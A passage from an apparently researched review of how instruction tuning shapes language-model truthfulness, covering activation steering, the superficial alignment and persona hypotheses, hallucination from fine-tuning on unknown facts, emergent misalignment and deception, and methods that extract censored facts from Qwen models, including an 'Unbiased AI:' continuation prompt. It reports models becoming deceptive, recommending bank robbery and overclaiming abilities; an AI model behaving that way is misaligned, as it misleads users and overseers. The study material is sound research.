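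These results suggest that tuning teaches models how to answer particular kinds of question, rather than to report whatever they represent. This can help or hurt their answers to other kinds of question. Tuning may be more likely to help with popular misconceptions, because contractors' example answers contain many correct facts of the same general kind.

### How much truth stays unsaid after tuning

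One way to look for unsaid truth in a tuned model is to push its activations towards "true" while it writes. If the answers improve without new training, tuning had left something unused. *Inference-Time Intervention* did this by choosing the attention heads whose probes best separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. While the model wrote each token, the researchers changed the output $x$ of those heads to

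$$x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Their chosen setting changed 48 heads with $\alpha = 15$.

They tested the method on LLaMA 7B, a base model, and on two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. With the method, Alpaca's score, which multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. Instruction tuning alone had hardly improved Alpaca's score, since the base model had scored about 30%.

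Hedging explains little of Alpaca's gain, because about 98% of its answers were still informative. It explains more of Vicuna's gain, because the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger pushes made the base model reply "I have no comment" more often.

The steered models had an advantage because $\theta$ came from other TruthfulQA questions and could partly represent the typical wording of the benchmark's true answers. Steering raised Alpaca's multiple-choice score by only four points. On three other tests of knowledge, the same directions raised the base model's accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points. They therefore captured something useful beyond TruthfulQA, but the effect was much smaller. Putting TruthfulQA examples in the base model's prompt gave a score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering.

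Newer tuned models start from much higher scores. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, 61.1% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ordinary answers were both truthful and informative, as were 76.1% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. The study then tried several ways to improve the Llama model's answers without retraining it. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Questions | Change |
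|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, best of four strengths | 100 | −2.0 |
| Contrasting the predictions of different layers, best of seven settings | 200 | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions | 100 | −2.0 |
| A small trained add-on that adjusts token probabilities | 817 | −2.0 |
| Asking the model to reason before answering | 200 | +12.0 |

With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so steering could still have a small benefit. A gain as large as Alpaca's is very unlikely, unless the study's version of the method worked less well than the original. The study reports no steering result for Qwen. In its logs, Qwen scored 80.0% with the trained add-on and 75.5% with reasoning first, but the logs don't include the number of questions, so we can't treat the differences from 76.1% as effects.

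Steering failed even though the Llama model had room to improve. Almost 40% of its answers were still false or uninformative, and the figure was about 60% when GPT-6 Astra, a stricter judge, graded them. Perhaps tuning had already done for this model what steering did for Alpaca, and the remaining mistakes have other causes. But Gekhman and colleagues found that tuned models still fail to say some of what they represent as true, and steering every answer in one general direction may not help with the gaps they measured.

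The gain from reasoning is hard to interpret because the model may work out an answer it did not represent at the start. In the experiment on logical conclusions, however, written reasoning raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50% to 90.2%, and a probe on its activations had already reached 89.8% before the model wrote anything. Reasoning may therefore work partly by letting a model use what it already represents.

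## Can a change of style make a model truthful?

A change of style can correct many misconceptions if the pretrained model has already learned the right answers. Researchers who changed only the output layer of four base models got most of the improvement on TruthfulQA that full tuning had produced. But a change of style can't add a fact the model never learned, and training a model to write like someone who knows more than it does can teach it to make things up.

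### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. On this view, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Web text already contains many ways of writing, such as those of forum threads, quizzes and manuals, so tuning would only have to pick out one.

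If a change of style can make a model truthful, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 600 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites and the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction, and 50 from an existing set of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in a uniform and helpful tone.

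Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

The crowd workers said which answer they preferred, which doesn't show that it was accurate. Zhou and colleagues also filtered the examples for quality. They took only top answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange, and kept another Reddit forum out of the training data because its top answers were not always reliable. LIMA therefore learned a helpful style from mostly accurate answers, so we can't tell from its success whether the style or the accuracy mattered.

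### Comparing the models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

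The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the two models agreed on the breed's name, weight and length.

This method can hide a disagreement about facts, because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's answer so far. Suppose the tuned model correctly writes "No, the penny would not kill you, because air resistance keeps it slow", and the base model would have started with "Yes". Once "No" is in place, the base model may well choose every later word the same way. The two models would then agree on more than 90% of the tokens, even though the base model's own answer would have been false.

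The researchers also tried to get the same behaviour without tuning. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three example answers in the style of ChatGPT. The examples cover renewable energy, a detective's interrogation and revenge on a friend who stole, so none debunks a popular myth.

GPT-4 rated the factual accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 3.78 with a bare template and 4.65 with URIAL, compared with 4.54 for the chat version. For the 7B model, the scores in the same order were 3.14, 4.16 and 4.26. Tuning could also make a correct answer wrong. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the base version of Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly said that it had, but the tuned version said that it had not.

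### What the hypothesis predicts for misconceptions

An imitative falsehood, as Lin, Hilton and Evans define it, is likely across the training text as a whole. It may still be unlikely in some kinds of writing. If $f$ stands for the format of the text, the chance of a true answer to question $q$ is

$$p(\text{true} \mid q) = \sum_f p(f \mid q)\; p(\text{true} \mid q, f)$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that tuning mainly changes $p(f \mid q)$, the choice of format. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model continues the penny question as idle chat 80% of the time and as a reference article 20% of the time. If the chat answers are true in 20% of cases and the article answers in 90%, the model is right 34% of the time overall. If tuning then makes it always write like a reference article, it will be right 90% of the time without having learned anything about pennies.

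A good prompt or a small set of examples should therefore bring most of the improvement, even if none of the examples mentions a myth. Tuning should also do little to improve answers about facts missing from the pretraining text.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The researchers froze the base model and added a trainable matrix $\Delta W$ to this step alone:

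$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Chen and colleagues trained $\Delta W$ to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. The modified model processes any given text exactly as the base model does and differs only in how it picks the next token. They call what $\Delta W$ can capture "superficial knowledge".

They also tested URIAL and fine-tuning on the LIMA examples. The percentages of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative were:

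| | Base | URIAL prompt | LIMA examples | New output layer | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34 | 41 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 45 | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 40 | failed | 44 | 65 | 74 |

The new output layer brought 94% of the gain from tuning in the smaller Llama, 67% in the larger one and about 74% in the other two models. Chen and colleagues conclude that much, but not all, of tuning is superficial. With only 100 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so the two-point gap in the smaller Llama could easily be chance. The other three gaps, of 9 to 16 points, all favour the tuned model and probably reflect a real difference.

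Chen and colleagues trained the output layer partly on the tuned models' answers to the other 717 TruthfulQA questions, so it could have learned the typical wording of the benchmark's true answers, such as "nothing happens". URIAL and LIMA, which lacked this advantage, produced less than a third of the gain in three of the four models, and LIMA lowered Mistral's score. A general assistant style therefore explains much less of the improvement than the new output layer's results suggest.

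$\Delta W$ can also change more than style. In the smaller Llama it contains about 131 million numbers. If the final activations separate true claims from false ones along some direction, as truth probes suggest, training can adjust $\Delta W$ to favour "No" whenever the activations fall on the false side. The model's answers would then more accurately reflect what it represents as true.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained another add-on for the smaller Llama that used only the base model's scores for its most likely tokens, not its activations. The smaller Llama scored 46% with this add-on, compared with 66% with the new output layer. The larger Llama scored 55% with the same add-on, the same as with its own new output layer. A general preference for certain words was apparently enough for the larger model, while the smaller one also benefited from information in its activations.

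### How much tuning is enough?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few fine-tuning examples are enough for tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and other base models on increasing numbers of maths problems and multi-step questions, and used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

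Chen and colleagues' bakery example shows the same split. A customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, and the base model just adds up the prices per dozen. With the new output layer, the model correctly works out $204, $160 and $330 for the three kinds, but adds them up to $894. The tuned model gives the right total, $694.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues had given their judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's only 0.24%. Preference comparisons like those used to evaluate LIMA can therefore miss a large difference in correctness, although GPT-4o's preferences did match accuracy on the other task.

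These results matter less for misconceptions than for maths, because it takes little reasoning to answer that a penny is harmless. They also depend on how we define "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a target score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it can use a model's weights $\theta$:

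$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis then is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. For example, a program that solves grade-school maths problems without a model would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. With the pretrained Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, solved 72.2% of the problems. Programs of this size consist mostly of a few lines of code to run the model and a compressed prompt.

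Higher target scores need longer programs. A score of 78.4% required a program about the size of a small image file. By this definition, the steady improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues found doesn't refute the hypothesis, because it shows only that better performance takes more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the output-layer test. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only when a linear layer can read it, and for the maths problems their methods found programs that were shorter and more accurate.

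They did not measure truthfulness, but their definition helps separate two kinds of false answer. One sentence telling the model to avoid popular myths might correct hundreds of misconceptions if the model has learned the true answers. No short program can do this for facts the model never learned. A day of the year takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so a program that supplied a million unknown birthdays would need at least 8.5 million bits.

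### Copying ChatGPT's manner

A model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn its style without its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

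The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They also trained separate copies on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of that test. The percentages correct were:

| | Base | Trained on broad ChatGPT answers | Trained on short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

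ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Broad imitation lowered accuracy, while the share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to at least 98%.

Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and so favoured short answers over chatty ones. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the test. Even if the imitators lost no knowledge, they didn't gain any, and they became much more convincing when they were wrong. The improvement from short factual answers fits the hypothesis better, because a suitable format could have helped the models use facts they already had.

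### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gudibande and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model on knowledge it lacks may teach it to guess, a point they credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among others.

Suppose a contractor's example answer gives a minor novelist's birthday as 4 March. If the model has already learned the date, training on the answer strengthens the connection between what it represents and what it writes. If it hasn't, nothing in its activations favours 4 March over any other day. It can memorise this one date, but over thousands of such examples it lowers the loss by learning to give a specific date whether or not it has one. The contractor can't tell which case applies, and the second is more common when the writer knows more facts that the model hasn't learned. Answers from a stronger model are therefore risky examples to imitate, since they can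 draw on such facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked it each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how often it was right. They then fine-tuned copies on equal numbers of facts from different groups. The table gives accuracy on new questions, first at the best point in training, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and then after 50 passes:

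| Facts in the training data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Partly known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the questions wrong that the base model had reliably answered. The harm came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula described the results well:

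$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the whole training set. Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on types of questions that were not in the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

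We would expect this if the model had picked up a habit of guessing, but memorising thousands of new facts might also have directly damaged its memory of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible cause, in which names from newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, so a developer who makes only a few passes through the data may see little of it.

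Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit more directly. They reasoned that when a model can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar questions, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. This gives it a single blind guess for all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

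Here $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $P$ is a distribution over answers that ignores the question.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and arranged the data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new questions that were familiar, the model still chose the right letter from all four. The less familiar a question was, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on two sets of ordinary trivia questions that differed only in the answers to the unfamiliar ones. The model gave specific wrong answers to new unfamiliar questions if those training answers were specific, and mostly answered that it didn't know if they were versions of "I don't know". The training answers to unfamiliar questions had therefore taught the model how to respond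 to other unfamiliar questions.

The same problem can enter RLHF through the reward model. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5, which knew more than Llama 2 7B, and another on texts by Llama 2 7B itself. Both learned from automatic fact-checks. The first reward model gave unfamiliar claims much too high a score, presumably because many of GPT-3.5's unfamiliar claims had been true. The percentages of true facts in the final models' texts were:

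| | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 47 | 45 |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53 | 54 |
| Reward model trained on Llama's own texts | 64 | 80 |

### Which version of the hypothesis survives

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style, even though most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. In their experiment, a copy of the model trained on facts it knew well later answered 60.1% of questions about partly known facts correctly, while a copy trained on partly known facts answered 69.9%. Both had learned the same question-and-answer format. If tuning taught only style, the choice of facts should not have mattered, as long as the model knew them.

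For factual truthfulness, the hypothesis holds up well on knowledge but not on style. A base model has probably already learned the true answers to most popular misconceptions, because debunkings of them are common on the web. Tuning can make those answers more likely, but how many of them the model gives depends on the content of the examples as well as their format. Tuning on 1,000 good examples of a helpful style brought only part of the gain.

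Better scores on TruthfulQA are also weak evidence that a model is truthful about obscure facts. The same tuning data could teach a model to stop repeating the penny myth, which it has seen debunked, and to make up a person's birthday when it has never seen the real one.

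## Does tuning make the model speak as a more truthful writer?

Tuning probably shifts a model towards imitating more truthful writers. Training on answers to fewer than 200 questions can make a model more truthful on unrelated topics, and training it to behave badly in one narrow area often makes it less truthful elsewhere. But most of this evidence would look the same if tuning had instead taught the model to report what it represents as true. The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict for questions that careful writers get wrong, and nobody seems to have used such questions to tell them apart in a full-sized model.

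### The persona hypothesis

No source on the web is right about everything, so it isn't obvious how a model could learn a general distinction between true and false from web text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that it learns to group sources that make similar claims in a similar style. The BBC and the New York Times agree on many facts and both write formally, while the conspiracy website InfoWars makes different claims in a different style. A model that represents the BBC and the New York Times as one kind of writer, a "truthful persona", can predict what one would write about a topic after seeing only the other's coverage.

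The hypothesis is that the model infers from the context what kind of writer produced it, represents this in its activations, and writes accordingly. It also holds that the model can do this only if truthful writers in the training text have features in common.

As with the superficial alignment hypothesis, we can write the model's answer $a$ to a question $q$ as a mixture, but over writers $w$ instead of formats:

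$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_w p(w \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, w)$$

*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous version and calls the first factor persona selection and the second persona realization. If tuning works by changing the writer, it changes persona selection but not persona realization.

Suppose a careful writer answers the penny question correctly 90% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). If tuning raises the careful writer's weight from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of a correct answer rises from $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$ to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$, even though neither writer's answers have changed.

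Bayes' rule shows what kind of training data would produce this shift. The odds for the careful writer have to rise from 3:7 to 9:1, a factor of 21. Each correct answer to a question like the penny one is 4.5 times as likely from the careful writer as from the careless one, so two such answers multiply the odds by about 20. Both writers would correctly name the capital of France, so that answer doesn't change the odds. Real training is much less efficient than this, but the persona hypothesis implies that a small number of examples should be enough, that they should help on unrelated topics, and that they should include questions on which careful and careless writers disagree.

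### Changing truthfulness across topics

Joshi and colleagues tested these ideas on the instruction-tuned model Alpaca. They first checked whether its activations could predict the truthfulness of an answer before it was written. They had an automatic judge mark Alpaca's answers to TruthfulQA questions, then trained probes to predict the marks from its activations on the question alone.

The best probe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%, compared with about 52% for random guesses in the right proportions. The probe did better as it received more of the question, and it beat chance in five of the six largest categories. But a question about a popular myth is more likely to get a false answer whoever is writing, so the probe may have detected trick questions rather than a type of writer. Joshi and colleagues think the signal probably reflects the question's style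 or a false assumption in it.

Their second experiment changed the model. They fine-tuned copies of Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, using either true or false answers, and tested them on the other 164 questions. They also tested them on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-Bench, after removing topics that overlapped with TruthfulQA. As a control, they trained further copies on equal numbers of ordinary questions from two other datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The percentages of true answers were:

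| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | BIG-Bench, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers helped even on categories left out of the training data. For example, when the researchers removed all questions about health, law, economics and eight other specialised fields, the model still improved on those fields almost as much as one trained on every category. Training on a fifth of TruthfulQA, about 160 questions, worked as well as training on four-fifths of it.

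Training on ordinary trivia did not help, which fits the idea that a model learns little from answers that careful and careless writers would both give. That idea does not explain why training on TriviaQA made the model worse. Perhaps the model learned from the short trivia answers to accept a question's premise and give a quick reply.

The gain is less clear on BIG-Bench, where the five-point increase from true answers is well within the margin of error of about ten points, although the 23-point drop from false answers is not. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from the wording of its true answers. That wording is similar across categories, so testing on a held-out category does not rule this out. Joshi and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote.

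We would also expect the same gains on unfamiliar topics from a model that had learned to report what it represents as true, so the gains alone don't favour the truthful-writer account. Training on false answers could help separate the two accounts, because a gullible writer repeats popular myths but still gets ordinary facts right, whereas a model that had learned to reverse its own judgement would get both wrong. Both test sets here consist of misconceptions, so they can't show which happened.

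### An artificial world with truthful writers

Joshi and colleagues needed control over the pretraining text to test the second part of the hypothesis, so they trained tiny four-layer models from scratch on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, one of which the researchers randomly labelled as true. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful agent would usually write 3 op 2 = 5, and an untruthful one would usually write 3 op 2 = 1.

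In one version of this world, some agents used every operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, while others used it at most 20% of the time. The truthful agents therefore formed a recognisable group. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no such group.

The researchers then added agents whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and tested what the model predicted for the fourth. In the world with a truthful group, the model predicted true answers from agents who had been truthful so far and false answers from those who had not. In the world without such a group, it predicted false answers even from the most truthful new agents, because the agent they most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator. Both models had seen correct equations for all four operators, so the difference came from whether the same agents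 tended to be right about all of them.

To test how the model arrives at its answer, Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer from the activations at the equals sign and another to read the false answer. For an untruthful agent, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. For a truthful agent, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right only 24% to 48% of the time. The model had apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that matched the agent. If large models do the same, tuning can correct a misconception by changing which answer the model selects, without teaching it a new answer.

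In this world, unlike the real one, an equation is "true" only because truthful agents write it, and nothing else in the data depends on which meaning is right. The experiment shows that a model can learn what a group of reliable writers would write, but it can't show whether the model distinguishes that from the truth, because the two are identical by design.

### Training the effect of a prompt into the weights

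Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built a more truthful character out of a prompt. Two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They then built this prompt $C$ into the model's weights with context distillation, which minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

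where $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $X$ is text from a large general corpus.

Context distillation makes text that would follow the prompt more probable, whereas fine-tuning on the prompt itself makes text like the prompt more probable. For example, if a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning the model on that list makes it more likely to write lists of numbers, but doesn't specifically teach it to start them at 64.

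Context distillation almost isolates the effect of a change of writer on truthfulness, because the model trains only on the base model's own predictions and receives no new facts. Scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA rose slightly, and only in the largest models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt with TruthfulQA examples helped much more than their own prompt. In terms of the mixture, a polite and accurate assistant is only weak evidence of a writer who rejects popular myths, much weaker than examples of the writer rejecting several of them.

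The prompt often led the larger models to avoid harmful behaviour, even though none of its fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The models apparently inferred the rest of the assistant's character from the examples.

Askell and colleagues did not consider this a full solution to honesty. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities and knowledge, and warned that it must not "simply imitate the responses expected from a seemingly humble and honest expert". One of their examples is a model that implies it can book a flight. Evans, Lin and Hilton noticed that the context-distilled model offered to look things up, which was a similar mistake. A truthful human writer could have made that offer sincerely, but the model had no access to the web.

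### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same idea to all of post-training. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters, and so many hypotheses about which character speaks in the assistant's turn. Each training example is evidence about that character. Training on input $x$ paired with output $y$ raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the assistant would answer $x$ with $y$, and lowers the weight of the others. To predict how training will generalise, we should therefore ask what sort of character would give that answer.

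One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. That number was once correct, and it is the answer we would expect from someone who uses those names. The model presumably still represented the current number as 50.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. On this view, training it to deny having any would be evidence that the assistant is a character who lies, which could make it less truthful about other things. Marks and colleagues recommend training it to reply that it can't share its instructions.

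Evidence from inside the models gives the view some support. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a direction in activation space separating the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. At least in those models, post-training appears to have selected from characters the base models could already represent.

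*The Persona Selection Model* does not rule out that post-training teaches new abilities, and it allows the assistant to vary between contexts or drop out of character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the view explains. They think a stricter version, in which fine-tuning only updates the weights of existing hypotheses, is too strong. Some studies have found that a small share of features exist only in tuned models, including features for refusal and for responses to false information.

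They also report an experiment in which the user promises the model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, but the message stops just before the result. When one task was a harmless probability problem and the other was planning a mass poisoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, its base model gave each result about half the time. The assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's turn, which we would not expect if tuning had only changed who speaks in the assistant's turn.

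Even a well-chosen character does not guarantee good answers. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the same description of an accountable professional on a range of tasks, such as spotting false premises and admitting when a task is impossible. The description helped on some tasks, made little difference on others and made the answers worse on a few.

### Training a bad character

If training on true answers can select a truthful writer, training on bad behaviour should select an untruthful one. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one area also behaves badly in others, is a natural test of this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing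 a bank.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to look for what had changed. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all of the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In a model misaligned by training on insecure code, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. It seems more likely that so few examples switched the model to a different character than that they rebuilt a damaged one.

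Wang and colleagues measured malice and illegal advice, not accuracy. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) also measured accuracy with TruthfulQA. GPT-4o scored 19.5 points lower after fine-tuning on insecure code, even though the training data contained no misconceptions. The researchers repeated the experiment on 12 open models, training each one twice and comparing it with a copy trained on secure code. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 of the 24 runs, while broader misalignment appeared in only seven. When they trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, truthfulness fell in seven of the 12 models.

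These results support the persona account only in part. If one bad character caused both the loss of truthfulness and the broader misalignment, the two should usually appear together, but only five of the 15 affected runs had both. In 11 of the 13 runs that lost truthfulness, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the loss by stopping training earlier, when the model had already learned 99% of the task on average.

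Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, separate false statements of fact from deception. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured how often each kind of behaviour occurred on other subjects. If the rate of a behaviour was $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A model that was deceptive in half of its answers before training, and had a shift of 0.425, would be deceptive in about 71% afterwards. The average shifts for five of the models were:

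| | Hallucination | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.730 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.406 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.001 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Gemma 4 became much more deceptive without making more factual errors. This makes sense if training selected a dishonest character, since a liar can know the facts and need not lie about all of them. Deception and factual errors rose together in some of the other models, but Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its false answers may reflect damage rather than a change of character. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8 hardly changed because their training method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

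Training a model on text about bad characters does not have the same effect as training an assistant to act like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely related to these persona features and found many stories about villains. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. This counts against the simple view that more text by bad writers makes a worse model. It fits the persona selection model well, because a story about a villain is evidence that its author writes about villains, not that the assistant is one.

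Emergent misalignment also seems to involve more than a change in which writer the model speaks as. In the Llama model that Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied, it changed a truth probe's readings much more than role-play training did.

### Models tuned to give false answers

Some Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, so researchers can study tuning that makes models less truthful without having to create a dishonest model themselves. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse, change the subject or make false claims. They occasionally answer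 correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the final test. For the answer key, they collected more than 1,500 facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and checked them with a model from Google. They preferred questions that sometimes got true answers over questions that the models always refused.

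They then tried several ways to get the truth out of the models without giving them any facts about the censored topics, and three worked best.

In the first, they dropped the chat template and had the model continue a plain document. The document describes a conversation between a user and a censored Chinese AI system, quotes an evasive reply, explains that a more objective AI would have answered differently, and ends with the words "Unbiased AI:". The continuations contained many more of the facts. They also contained falsehoods, but often as examples of what a censored model would say.

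The second method put 16 TruthfulQA questions in the prompt, each with a correct answer that the censored model had generated. The third fine-tuned the model on general honesty data, such as conversations in which an assistant admits to an earlier deception. Fine-tuning worked especially well on the smaller Qwen model. Over ten attempts at each question, the original model's answers included 26% of the facts and the fine-tuned model's included 73%.

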